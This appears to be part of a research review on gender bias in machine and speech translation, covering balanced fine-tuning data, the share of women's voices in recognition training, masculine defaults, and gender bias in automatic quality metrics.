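Balancing the larger set had little effect. In Spanish it worked slightly less well than fine-tuning on the original sentences, and in Hebrew it widened the gap. This is probably because the baseline system translated the swapped sentences and often gave the women in them masculine forms, which left the translations imbalanced even though the English was balanced. Choubey and colleagues avoided much of this problem by filtering their translations.

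The 388 occupation sentences had reliable translations, and each occupation appeared once for a man and once for a woman. Training on them raised accuracy on WinoMT by 14 to 19 points. Only part of that gain came from training on occupations that are also in the test. When Saunders and Byrne replaced the sentences about WinoMT occupations with ones such as "The tall woman finished her work", accuracy still rose by 5 to 15 points.

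The control sentences about tall women can't teach a model the German word for a female mechanic, and a few hundred sentences barely change the ratio in a corpus of 17.5 million. The models must therefore already have been able to produce many of the feminine forms they had been failing to use. Fine-tuning probably made them less likely to default to masculine forms or more responsive to "her", either of which is easier than teaching them new words.

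But the fine-tuning also lowered BLEU on general text by 0.9 to 1.9 points, because training on repetitive sentences makes a model lose some of what it has learned. When Saunders and Byrne trained the German model for longer on the same sentences, accuracy reached 85.3% but BLEU dropped by 6.2 points.

They avoided this by combining two models. The baseline translates a sentence, a program lists versions of that translation with different gender endings, and the fine-tuned model chooses among them. With the model from the fourth row of the table, German accuracy was 74.5% and BLEU was the same as the baseline's. With the version trained for longer, the method also raised the accuracy of Google Translate's 2019 German output from 59.4% to 80.0%, without access to Google's model or its training data.

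*Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary, 2023) found a simpler remedy. Adding a few hundred random sentences from the original training data to the 388 occupation sentences restored most of the lost translation quality and kept most of the gain in gender accuracy.

They also made better counterfactual pairs. They selected short training sentences that contained one occupation and one pronoun, then swapped the gender in both languages. To change the translation, they used a program that finds and rewrites every word that has to agree with the occupation, rather than translating the altered English. "Le soldat allemand est très content" (the German soldier is very happy) became "La soldate allemande est très contente". The datasets had 413 sentences for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian, while the base systems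 had learned from 35 million to 135 million pairs.

| Target language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Delta G before | Delta G after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.8 | 77.2 | 18.3 | −4.4 |
| French | 53.5 | 70.6 | 10.3 | −7.6 |
| Italian | 41.2 | 57.3 | 32.2 | 4.4 |

BLEU fell by no more than 0.3 points on any test set. Saunders and Byrne's swapped sentences gave poor results, and the contrast suggests that the quality of the feminine translations matters more than the amount of balanced text.

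### Balanced text can keep its stereotypes

Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, balanced the number of sentences about men and women in natural text, which leaves any link between gender and occupation in place. They collected English-Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies, about 27,000 from articles on women and 47,000 from articles on men, and deleted sentences about men until the numbers were equal. Their baseline system was trained on 2 million sentences from Europarl.

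Fine-tuning on the biographies alone raised WinoMT accuracy only from 46.6% to 48.3%. Fine-tuning on the biographies and Europarl together gave the highest accuracy, 49.8%. It also raised feminine F1 from 31.3 to 41.7 while masculine F1 stayed at about 60, so Delta G fell from 28.5 to 18.2. BLEU improved from 26.9 to 28.7.

Nearly all of the gain came from sentences that fit occupational stereotypes, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.3%. Accuracy on sentences that go against stereotypes hardly changed (44.3% to 44.5%). The system became better at producing feminine forms, but mainly for jobs it already associated with women.

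Costa-jussà and de Jorge also trained a system from scratch on Europarl and the balanced biographies, and its accuracy was 47.3%, barely above the baseline's. They did not fine-tune a model on the biographies with the extra sentences about men left in, so their results can't separate the effect of having equal numbers of sentences about men and women from the effect of training on more biographies.

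The German and Spanish models of Eluz and colleagues also became more stereotyped, even though their fine-tuning sentences paired every occupation with both "he" and "she". In German, Delta S rose from 12.5 to 21.5 as Delta G fell below zero. Perhaps fine-tuning made feminine forms easier to produce, but the models used them mostly for jobs that the frozen layers still associated with women.

Balancing the training text can reduce stereotyping. When Naik and colleagues trained a model on counterfactual pairs, occupation sentences and random sentences, its accuracy on anti-stereotypical input rose from 52.0% to 78.7% in Spanish, from 41.4% to 71.1% in French and from 34.9% to 59.2% in Italian. They adjusted the whole model, not only its embedding layer. The sentences in each counterfactual pair also differed only in gender, so neither the occupation nor the context could predict the correct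 gender.

### Does the model know who "she" is?

These accuracy figures may overstate what the models learned. WinoMT sentences mention two people, but the scoring program checks only the one the pronoun refers to. A model could therefore score well by making both people feminine whenever a sentence contains "she".

Naik and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models often applied a pronoun's gender to a second person whose gender the sentence didn't reveal. In "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", only the driver is known to be a woman. The baseline French system made both people men, and the fine-tuned one made both women ("la coiffeuse" and "la conductrice"). WinoMT counts the second translation as correct because the driver is a woman. The same thing happened often in Spanish and Italian, and it also happened with the occupation sentences that Saunders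 and Byrne had written.

The design of the added data may encourage the shortcut. Saunders and Byrne's sentences mention only one person, so a model can translate them without working out whom the pronoun refers to. Choubey and colleagues' filter removed every feminine sentence with a masculine word in its translation, so the remaining examples could teach a model to use feminine words throughout any sentence containing "she". More balanced data would then make the model respond better to pronouns without making it better at working out whom they refer to. This would still improve translations of texts about one woman, but it could introduce errors in texts about a woman and a man.

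Training on the French counterfactual data also caused Naik and colleagues' models to sometimes translate "she" as "il" ("he"), which the baseline did not do. The swapping program had changed pronouns in English but missed some of them in French, so some sentence pairs called a client "she" in English but both "la cliente" and "il" in French. The models did not make the reverse error, probably because the selected sentences contained about three times as many instances of "he" as "she", so swapping wrongly paired "she" with "il" much more often than "he" with "elle".

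### Influences other than the data

Researchers can also change how a model learns without changing its data. In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied translation from French into English with sentences such as "La boulangère a terminé son travail" ("The baker has finished her work"). The French word "son" can mean "his" or "her", so the system has to get the baker's gender from the noun or article.

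Wisniewski and colleagues tested a French-to-English system whose training text contained "his" twice as often as "her". When a French article marked the person's gender, the system chose the correct English pronoun for 77% to 85% of the men but only 32% to 33% of the women. The researchers argue that a model can often predict "his" correctly without using the French text, so training does little to teach it the connection between French gender marking and the English pronoun.

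They then trained the system with an extra penalty for confusing "his", "her" and "its". Accuracy for women rose by 2 to 3 points and accuracy for men stayed almost the same. So the way a model learns from imbalanced data has some effect of its own on the gap, although this change removed only a small part of it.

mBART, which has about eight times as many parameters and had seen at least a hundred times as many English sentences, did far better. It was right for 61% to 65% of the women and 73% to 84% of the men. Its training data differed in too many ways to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's size, the amount of text or its gender balance.

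The experiments with a few hundred sentences suggest that the gender balance of fine-tuning data could affect large language models more than the amount of data would imply. But Saunders and Byrne's models were trained only to translate. A large language model also learns gender associations from vast amounts of text in a single language, and fine-tuning on balanced sentence pairs might not override them.

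## Does the balance of men's and women's voices matter in speech translation?

In speech translation, a gender gap can affect the speaker as well as the people a sentence mentions. A system can misrecognize a woman's words and so mistranslate them, even when they have nothing to do with gender. It can also recognize every word correctly and still translate a woman's "I was born in Mumbai" as if a man had said it. In experiments, adding recordings of women reduces recognition errors mainly when the training data contain very few women. The gender given to "I" depends much more on the translations paired with the recordings, and on whether the system passes on information about the voice, than on how many women were recorded.

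### What happens to the voice

A cascade transcribes speech with a recognition model and then translates the transcript with a text model, so recognition errors carry over into the translation. The text model receives only the words, without the speaker's voice. The words "I've never been there" don't indicate the speaker's gender, though Italian needs "stata" for a woman and "stato" for a man. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) reports that text models could not reliably recover the speaker's gender from such sentences in MuST-SHE.

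A direct system translates from the audio without a transcript. Its encoder converts the recording into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses them to write the translation word by word, so the speaker's voice can influence the choice between the feminine "stata" and the masculine "stato". This is not always desirable because, as Gaido and colleagues point out, the voice can be a misleading guide to gender for children, transgender people and people with vocal impairments.

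*Hearing to Translate* (2025) found that cascades still outperformed most language models that take speech as input, with Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni as the main exceptions. Most systems translated male and female speakers about equally well. Cascades had substantial gender gaps when the text model was Gemma 3, but much smaller ones when it was Tower+, a specialised translation model.

### Changing who speaks in the training data

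Most experiments that control the balance of voices test speech recognition, not translation. They measure the word error rate, which is the number of words a system replaces, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, trained speech recognition systems on audiobook recordings from Librispeech. Three training sets had 3,816 recordings each, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Two smaller sets each had readers of only one gender.

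| Training set | Women's recordings | Men's recordings | Error rate for women | Error rate for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0 | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| 30% women | 1,145 | 2,671 | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% women | 1,908 | 1,908 | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 70% women | 2,671 | 1,145 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Women only | 2,671 | 0 | 10.9% | 12.7% |

Results were worst when a set left out one gender. Among the three mixed sets, the gap between men's and women's error rates shrank from 2.6 points with 30% women to 1.3 points with 70%. The gap was statistically significant at the 1% level only in the set with 30% women. Men's error rate was the same whether the set had 2,671 recordings by men or 1,145.

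The table also helps separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of examples. The women-only set and the 70% set contain the same 2,671 recordings by women, but the 70% set adds 1,145 recordings by men. This addition lowered the error rate for women from 10.9% to 9.6%, even though it reduced women's share of the recordings. Much of what a model learns from men's speech evidently applies to women's speech too, which is not true of gendered word forms.

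The choice of individual speakers also mattered. Garnerin and colleagues drew two more training sets at random, both with equal numbers of recordings by women and men. The system trained on one set had an average error rate of 9.3%, and the system trained on the other had 7.7%. That difference is about as large as the gap between women and men within each system.

This makes some later results hard to interpret. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 11 mixes of Librispeech recordings, ranging from all men to all women. Before fine-tuning, the model's error rate was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. Fine-tuning only on men's recordings reduced these rates to 8.5% and 8.4%, almost closing the gap.

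ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data with 60% to 70% women gives the best combination of accuracy and fairness. But the error rate for women fell from 9.1% with 60% women to 7.5% with 70%, then rose to 9.6% with 80%, on a test set of only 33 speakers. The choice of recordings in each mix could easily cause such changes. Averaging the results removes most of the pattern. The error rate for women averaged 8.6% both in the six models with at most half women and in the five with more. For men, the averages were 9.0% and 9.4%. Whisper had already been trained on 680,000 hours of speech, so these results apply only to the balance of the fine-tuning data.

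### Learning from voices without transcripts

Many speech models first learn from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting the next stretch of audio or reconstructing an altered part. Developers then train them for a specific task with a much smaller amount of labelled data.

In *Don't Speak Too Fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) varied the share of women's speech in this first stage. They trained two kinds of model, TERA and APC, on 100 hours of Librispeech, of which women spoke 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% or 100%. To reduce the influence of individual speakers, they drew three random samples for each mix. They then tested the models on five tasks: recognising speech sounds, spotting keywords, identifying speakers, classifying the intent of spoken commands and recognising emotions.

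Models generally did best when trained on balanced data, and most did worst when trained on speech from only one gender. Adding a small amount of speech from the missing gender brought models level with those trained on balanced data, and sometimes above them.

As the share of men rose, accuracy for women fell quickly in speaker identification and, for APC, in the recognition of speech sounds. Raising the share of women to between 10% and 20% closed this gap. The balance hardly affected emotion recognition. Meng and colleagues describe the overall effect of gender imbalance as slight. By contrast, playing the training audio at double speed raised the error rate for speech sounds from about 50% to 65% in both models.

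None of the five tasks is translation, but a 2022 experiment included it, using wav2vec 2.0, another method of learning from recordings without transcripts. The researchers compared models trained on voices of only one gender with a model trained on a balanced mix. When they fine-tuned the whole model for speech recognition, the single-gender models performed worse overall. When they used the models only to convert audio into features for another system, the balanced model did not always give the best recognition or translation. In both cases, the relative difference in performance between female and male speakers changed little.

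Women account for about 30% of the speech in the translation corpora that researchers have counted, including MuST-C and Microsoft's much larger dataset. That is well above the 10% to 20% that restored most of the performance in Meng and colleagues' experiments, so moving from 30% to 50% would probably reduce speech recognition errors only slightly. However, the 10% to 20% figure comes from experiments with two small models and English audiobooks.

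### Do recognition systems mishear women more often?

If a shortage of women's voices were the main cause of recognition errors, systems should do worse on women almost everywhere. Some early results fit this pattern. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019) tested a system trained on French radio and television, where women were about a third of the speakers. The error rate was 27% higher for women than for men among people who spoke only occasionally, and 32% higher in spontaneous speech. The gap varied with the speaker's role and the type of speech. The researchers did not train a second system on balanced data to isolate the effect of the imbalance.

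Results for newer systems are much less consistent. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on up to 19 languages. On average, both models recognised women's speech better than men's in two of the three datasets, but the gender with the advantage varied by language, dataset and model.

Attanasio and colleagues found that speakers' pitch, loudness, speed and choice of words did not reliably predict the gaps. However, Whisper tended to do relatively better on women in languages where a simple classifier could more easily tell women from men using the model's internal representations (a correlation of −0.65 across 19 languages). They could not check the role of training data because neither developer had published the gender balance of its data.

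They also compared men with people who had registered their gender as "other". The error rate was often higher for the second group. For example, it was 37% higher for Whisper in German. But each language had only 8 to 86 recordings from this group, so these figures are very uncertain.

*Speech Robust Bench* (2024), which tests recognition of distorted audio, found the same variation. Models did worse on women in English and Spanish audiobooks but worse on men in TED talks, meeting recordings and Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers. Men give most TED talks, so models do not always recognize the majority gender in a type of recording better.

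In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, five of which use a large language model to write the transcript. On Common Voice, no model's error rate for one gender was more than 12% above its rate for the other. On Fair-Speech, where all participants read the same sentences, one model made 2.4 times as many errors on one gender as on the other. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the varied sentences in Common Voice hide differences in how well models handle the voices themselves.

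### How a system chooses the gender of "I"

Recognising women's speech well does not ensure that a system translates it with feminine forms. SeamlessM4T often recognised women better than men in Attanasio and colleagues' tests, but it rarely uses feminine forms when a woman talks about herself. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* compared it with another recent system, ZeroSwot, and with an older encoder-decoder model. The table gives averages for translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Gender accuracy covers only the annotated words that a system produced in either the masculine or the feminine form. COMET scores overall translation quality automatically.

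| System | Gender detectable in the encoder's output (F1) | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older encoder-decoder | 95 | 79% | 92% | 75 |
| ZeroSwot | 61 | 51% | 75% | 84 |
| SeamlessM4T | 54 | 14% | 90% | 80 |

The first column shows how well a classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the numbers that reach the decoder, the part of the system that writes the translation. Both newer systems connect a speech encoder to an existing text translation model through an adapter, which compresses the encoder's output into a form the text model can use. In ZeroSwot, the classifier's F1 score was 90 before the adapter and 61 after it, so most of the information about the speaker's gender was lost before it reached the decoder.

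MuST-C was the older model's only translation training data, and men do about 70% of the talking in it. Still, the model was far more accurate for women than SeamlessM4T was. The systems differ in both design and training data, so it's unclear from this comparison how much each contributed to the gap. But the older model's results show that a model can learn to use feminine forms for most women from a corpus of mostly male voices.

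Some speech models released since then can identify a speaker's gender very well. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), Qwen3-Omni did so for 98.3% of 180 recordings and OmniVinci for 78.3%, while LFM2-Audio got half right, no better than guessing. The researchers asked the models to identify the speaker's gender but did not test translation, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-Omni would use the speaker's gender to choose between "stata" and "stato".

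### A masculine default that the voice can override

The older encoder-decoder model is the Transformer that Conti and colleagues studied. They found that it does not simply copy each word's usual gender from its training data. To find out which parts of a recording mattered, they masked small areas of its spectrogram, a map of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and checked whether the gender in the translation changed.

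When masking did change the gender, the most influential word was "I" in 36% to 46% of cases, depending on the language. The word has no gender in English, but its pronunciation carries information about the speaker's voice. The model relied less on pitch than on formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels and also differ between typical male and female voices. Changing only the pitch of a recording would therefore not reliably hide the speaker's gender from the model.

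Masking turned between 52% and 67% of feminine translations masculine, but only between 19% and 25% of masculine translations feminine. We would expect this if the model used masculine forms by default and feminine forms only when there was evidence for them in the voice.

The masculine default only partly explains how often a model misgenders women. Without any audio, the Transformer's decoder gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%. The Conformers had a weaker masculine preference, at 63% to 64%, but misgendered women much more often because their translations followed that preference more closely and made less use of the speaker's voice.

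### Learning the default from a text model

A direct system can also acquire a masculine default from a text translation model. In 2020, Gaido and colleagues trained direct systems partly through knowledge distillation, in which a system learns to match the probabilities that a text model gives to each word. This improves overall quality because text models are trained on far more translations, but a text model doesn't receive the speaker's voice as input. The table shows gender accuracy for English-Italian.

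| Model | Feminine words | Masculine words |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | 16% | 88% |
| Speech model after imitating it | 21% | 85% |
| Speech model after further training on reference translations | 34% | 80% |

The last stage of training used the same speech translation corpora as the stage before it, so the voices in the data were the same. Feminine accuracy rose by 13 points because the researchers changed the output the model was trained to reproduce.

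Gaido and colleagues then gave their systems the speaker's gender. The most accurate approach was to fine-tune one model on women's talks and another on men's. When the men's data were cut to match the women's, the two models got 80% of feminine words and 94% of masculine words right in Italian. With all the data, they got 80% and 95%. The women's model was the same in both cases, so the comparison tested only whether extra data helped the men's model.

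They also tried a single model that received a tag stating the speaker's gender. Discarding the extra talks by men again brought no clear benefit, with accuracy on feminine words at 69% with the reduced data and 70% with all of it. But when they used all the data, they repeated women's examples so that each training batch had equal numbers of women and men. The result suggests that developers who balance the batches have no reason to discard recordings, but it doesn't show that imbalance is harmless.

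A later experiment got better results without balancing the data. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023), in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, trained a tagged model from scratch on the unbalanced MuST-C data. It reached 84.0% accuracy for women and 92.7% for men. When the researchers added a training step that discouraged the encoder from retaining information about the speaker's gender, accuracy fell to 70.9% for women and rose slightly, to 93.2%, for men. They had hoped the model would follow the tag more closely, but it used masculine forms more often.

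### Correcting the translations

Bansal and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the wording of the training translations matters. They started with a system trained on Microsoft's machine-translated speech corpus. In Spanish, it gave the right gender to 98.6% of men's words but only 10.1% of women's. If the labelled part of the corpus is typical, women spoke almost 29 million of its roughly 90 million utterances, but the translations of their speech were mostly masculine.

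The researchers selected utterances with a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my" (19.4% of the corpus), since these are the most likely to need a gendered form for the speaker. They sampled 2 million of these, with equal numbers from women and men, and had GPT-4 rewrite the translations to match the speaker's gender while changing as few words as possible. GPT-4 used the right gender for the speaker 93% to 94% of the time in a check on separate data.

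They then fine-tuned the system on the corrected translations, mixed with some ordinary utterances to preserve its general quality.

| Translation into | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10.1% | 87.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Italian | 8.8% | 84.7% | 96.6% | 96.1% |

BLEU on the women's sentences rose by 3.9 points in Spanish and 2.5 in Italian, while BLEU on the men's sentences fell by less than a point.

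Bansal and colleagues also balanced the fine-tuning sample, using equal numbers of women and men, while the original corpus had about twice as many men. They also added a training objective that rewarded the encoder for identifying the speaker's gender. Neither change is likely to be the main cause of a gain of more than 75 points. Training on more women's voices would not have led the system to use feminine forms if the translations had stayed masculine. The extra objective helped more in mixes with a larger share of ordinary utterances than the final version had. But the researchers did not fine-tune a system on balanced voices with uncorrected translations, so they can't say exactly how much the corrections contributed.

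They also built a version that lets users choose masculine or feminine forms instead of having the system infer gender from the voice. In feminine mode, it used the right forms 89.1% of the time in Spanish and 87.5% in Italian, across speakers of both genders. This avoids misleading cues from voices, but it still offers only two genders.

These results suggest different remedies for recognition errors and for mistakes in the gender of "I". Adding women's voices to a corpus that has almost none should reduce recognition errors, but the benefit is likely to be small once women make up about 30% of the speech. It would do little to correct the gender of "I" if the new recordings also came with masculine translations. Correcting the translations is more promising for that problem, provided the system's decoder receives the speaker's gender from the voice or a tag.

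## Can unbalanced test data and biased metrics lead developers to favour one gender?

Developers usually compare translation systems by their average scores, and the larger group counts for more in an average. If a test set mentions one gender more often, developers could therefore favour systems that work better for that gender. However, no published experiment appears to have shown that changing the gender balance of a development or test set changes which system scores highest. There is stronger evidence that BLEU can miss large differences in how well systems translate references to women, and that many automatic metrics give higher scores to masculine translations.

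### How the balance of a test set could decide the winner

Suppose system A scores 90 on masculine input and 60 on feminine input, while system B scores 86 and 72. The table shows their average scores on test sets with different gender ratios.

| Masculine to feminine sentences | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 86.25 | 84.25 |
| 3:1 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 1:1 | 75 | 79 |

On the 7:1 test set, a developer would choose A, although it is much worse for women. B scores 4 points lower than A on masculine input and 12 points higher on feminine input, so A has the higher overall score only if masculine sentences outnumber feminine ones by more than three to one.

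Choubey and colleagues found a ratio of about 7:1 in English-German training data, but test sets can be less skewed. NTREX has about 1.2 masculine words for every feminine one. At that ratio, the imbalance would change the developer's choice only if B's gain for women were between 1 and 1.2 times its loss for men. In the larger MuST-C test set, where men speak 70% of the segments, the range would be 1 to 2.3 times.

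Most test sentences do not mention a man or a woman, so the scores for both genders count for less in the overall score. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 sentences do, and the systems score equally on the other 900. A's lead on the 7:1 test set then shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, and B's lead on the balanced one shrinks from 4 points to 0.4. If A were half a point better on the other 900 sentences, it would score higher on both test sets. Balancing the gendered sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will choose the system that is better for women.

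These figures are only approximate for BLEU, which pools word matches across the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores.

### Does this happen with real systems?

Some published results let us check whether a different gender balance would have changed the winner. Currey and colleagues trained four models per language on public data and reported BLEU separately for feminine and masculine input. These are the German results:

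| Model | Feminine input | Masculine input |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| With preceding context | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| With Choubey and colleagues' filtered data | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| With both | 12.8 | 13.2 |

The baseline was best on feminine input, and the model with filtered data was best on masculine input. If we average the two scores, the model with filtered data scores higher on any test set that is balanced or mostly masculine. It would fall behind only if feminine sentences outnumbered masculine ones by at least four to one. In French and Russian, the same model was best for both genders. A masculine skew in the test data would therefore not have changed the choice of model in any of the three languages, although the sample is small and the models scored low.

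Test data can also change how biased a single system appears. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. The test sets were the original data, in which more than 90% of the nurses are women, and two versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, one made by deleting biographies and the other by repeating them.

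Balancing the test data hardly changed the differences in recall between women and men, but it reversed the pattern in the differences in precision. On the original test data, the precision differences had a correlation of 0.71 with women's share of each occupation in the training data. On the balanced versions, the correlations were −0.80 and −0.89. A researcher could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same classifier, depending on which test data they used.

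Precision depends on how many nurses of each gender the test set contains, while recall is less sensitive to the mix. In translation, the mix therefore affects Delta G more than Delta R, because only Delta G uses precision. Orgad and Belinkov did not use the test sets to choose between systems, so their experiment doesn't show that an unbalanced test set leads developers to choose a worse system.

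### When the score misses the difference

A balanced test set helps little if the score hardly reflects gender. In a 2022 study of speech translation, Savoldi and colleagues compared systems that differed only in how they built words. Some used byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into fragments, while others built every word from single characters. The table shows results on MuST-SHE, which has similar numbers of segments from women and men.

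| Target language and method | BLEU | Accuracy on feminine words | Accuracy on masculine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, byte-pair | 27.4 | 49.0% | 80.7% |
| Spanish, characters | 27.2 | 58.9% | 80.5% |
| French, byte-pair | 24.0 | 51.7% | 77.2% |
| French, characters | 23.5 | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| Italian, byte-pair | 20.4 | 49.9% | 79.0% |
| Italian, characters | 19.1 | 52.9% | 86.7% |

A developer who relied on BLEU would choose byte-pair encoding in all three languages, even though the character systems were 3 to 12 points more accurate on feminine words. The gender balance of the test set can't explain that choice. If the developer had compared gender accuracy instead, the French character system would have scored higher unless the test set had more than five masculine words for every feminine one.

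Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2021), in *How to Split*, had already compared five ways of splitting words and found that byte-pair encoding, the standard method at the time, led to more gender bias. They proposed combining it with character-based splitting to keep the overall translation quality of byte-pair encoding while handling gender better.

The choice of checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in training, also affects gender accuracy. In Savoldi and colleagues' experiments, BLEU began to level off after about 20 passes through the data, while gender accuracy continued to fluctuate and improve. Masculine and feminine accuracy often moved in opposite directions, so choosing a different checkpoint could raise accuracy for one gender and lower it for the other.

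The largest changes came in sentences where speakers referred to themselves. The Italian character system's accuracy on women's words rose from 11% after 9 passes through the training data to 60% after 36. By then, validation loss, which developers usually use to choose a checkpoint, had already stopped improving.

When systems differ widely in quality, those with higher BLEU scores often translate gender more accurately too. In *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020) tested systems from an annual translation competition on English into Czech, German, Polish and Russian. BLEU correlated with accuracy on WinoMT at 0.66, and systems with higher BLEU tended to have a smaller Delta G. Choosing the best system by BLEU would therefore often help women as well.

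Part of this correlation may come from differences between languages, because Kocmi and colleagues appear to have pooled all four, and BLEU scores are not comparable across languages. Systems with higher BLEU also had a slightly larger Delta S, the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical input. But a small Delta S does not always mean that a system handles gender well. The Polish system with the smallest Delta S (4.3) had a Delta G of 50.3 and got only 46% of people's genders right, probably because it made almost everyone masculine.

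COMET, a newer metric that uses a neural network, doesn't remove the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* found that the ranking of models by COMET only partly matched their ranking by gender accuracy.

### Metrics that score masculine translations higher

Quality estimation metrics score a translation without a human reference. Many are neural networks that take the source sentence and its translation and output a score meant to match human judgments. Developers use these metrics to filter training data and to choose between candidate translations, so a gender bias in the metric can affect the translation system.

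In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested 11 of these metrics on translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Seven were specialised metrics from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families. The other four were language models, including GPT-4o, which the researchers asked to rate each translation from 0 to 100.

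The researchers used pairs of human translations that differed only in their gendered words, so only those words could explain a difference in score. When the source left gender ambiguous, both versions were equally correct, but nearly all the metrics scored the masculine one higher. The main exception was MetricX in German, which showed no significant difference. The bias grew with model size in both the CometKiwi family and the open language models. Most metrics also scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones, even though the neutral versions added no information that wasn't in the source.

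*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) later measured the size of the difference on some of the same datasets. In French, CometKiwi 22 scored feminine translations about 2% lower than masculine ones on average, and the larger CometKiwi 23 XL scored them about 10% lower.

When the source makes the gender clear, the metric should score the correct version higher. Zaranis and colleagues tested this both with the gender cue in the same sentence and with it only in the preceding one. The table shows results for five of the metrics, averaged across languages. An error ratio above 1 means more errors on feminine input.

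| Metric | Errors, cue in same sentence | Feminine-to-masculine error ratio | Errors on masculine input, cue in preceding sentence | Errors on feminine input, cue in preceding sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 10% | 28% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 8% | 19% |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 9% | 37% |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 24% | 61% |

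When the cue was in the same sentence, 10 of the 11 metrics made more errors on feminine input on average. But some of the error ratios are based on few errors. There are only 300 pairs per language, and CometKiwi 23 XXL's ratio ranged from 0.27 in Arabic to 2.0 in Russian.

The gap was much larger when the cue was in the preceding sentence. The specialised metrics normally assess one sentence at a time, so the researchers added the preceding sentence to the source and a machine translation of it to the output. Without that translation, CometKiwi 22 made more errors on masculine input (32%) than on feminine input (25%). Adding the translation cut the masculine error rate to 10% but raised the feminine rate to 28%. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the translated context may itself have pushed the metrics towards masculine forms.

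In this test, CometKiwi 22's reported error rate was 6.7 times as high on feminine input as on masculine input. That figure is the average of the ratios for individual languages, so a few very low masculine error rates can inflate it. Dividing the average feminine error rate by the average masculine one gives 2.8, which is still a large gap.

GPT-4o's error rates were also high because Zaranis and colleagues counted ties as errors. GPT-4o often gave round scores such as 90 or 95, and it gave both versions the same score in 38% of the tests with preceding context. Mistral 7B, which gave the same score 85% of the time, looked almost unbiased on ambiguous input because it rarely distinguished the two versions. A metric therefore needs to give both versions equal scores when either gender is correct, and to score the correct version higher when only one is.

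The results were similar for machine translations. The researchers took pairs of translations from Google Translate, keeping only those in which both translations had the correct gender and similar BLEU scores. On average, all seven specialised metrics made more errors on feminine input, with feminine-to-masculine error ratios from 1.17 to 1.96.

### Effects on filtering and on choosing translations

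Developers often remove sentence pairs whose quality score is below a threshold, and this can remove more feminine translations than masculine ones. Zaranis and colleagues illustrated this with Italian translations of ambiguous English sentences, scored by CometKiwi 23 XXL. A threshold of 0.8 would keep 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones. A set that started with equal numbers of each would then have 1.2 masculine translations for every feminine one, and a set that started at 7:1 would become about 8.3:1.

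This result covers only one metric, one language and one threshold, and the researchers did not train a system on the filtered data. But it shows that filtering with a metric can make data more unbalanced even when the discarded translations are as good as the ones that remain. It also shows that testing a metric only on source sentences that state the gender is not enough, since CometKiwi 23 XXL made the fewest errors on those.

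Developers can also use metrics to choose between candidate translations. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence in six languages, then used a metric to pick the best. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next word at each step. They measured gender skew as the number of matches with feminine references minus the number with masculine ones, so a more negative score means more masculine output.

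| Method | COMET, feminine reference | COMET, masculine reference | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.7 | 88.5 | −45.7 |
| Best of 50, chosen by CometKiwi 22 | 87.7 | 89.4 | −46.8 |
| Best of 50, chosen by CometKiwi 23 XXL | 87.5 | 89.1 | −43.5 |

Both metrics improved quality, but one made the output slightly more masculine and the other, CometKiwi 23 XXL, made it slightly less so. The paper's general claim that this method amplifies gender bias is therefore too strong. CometKiwi 23 XXL had shown the stronger preference for masculine translations in the paired tests, so a metric's preference between two sentences that differ only in gender evidently does not predict its effect on a varied set of candidates.

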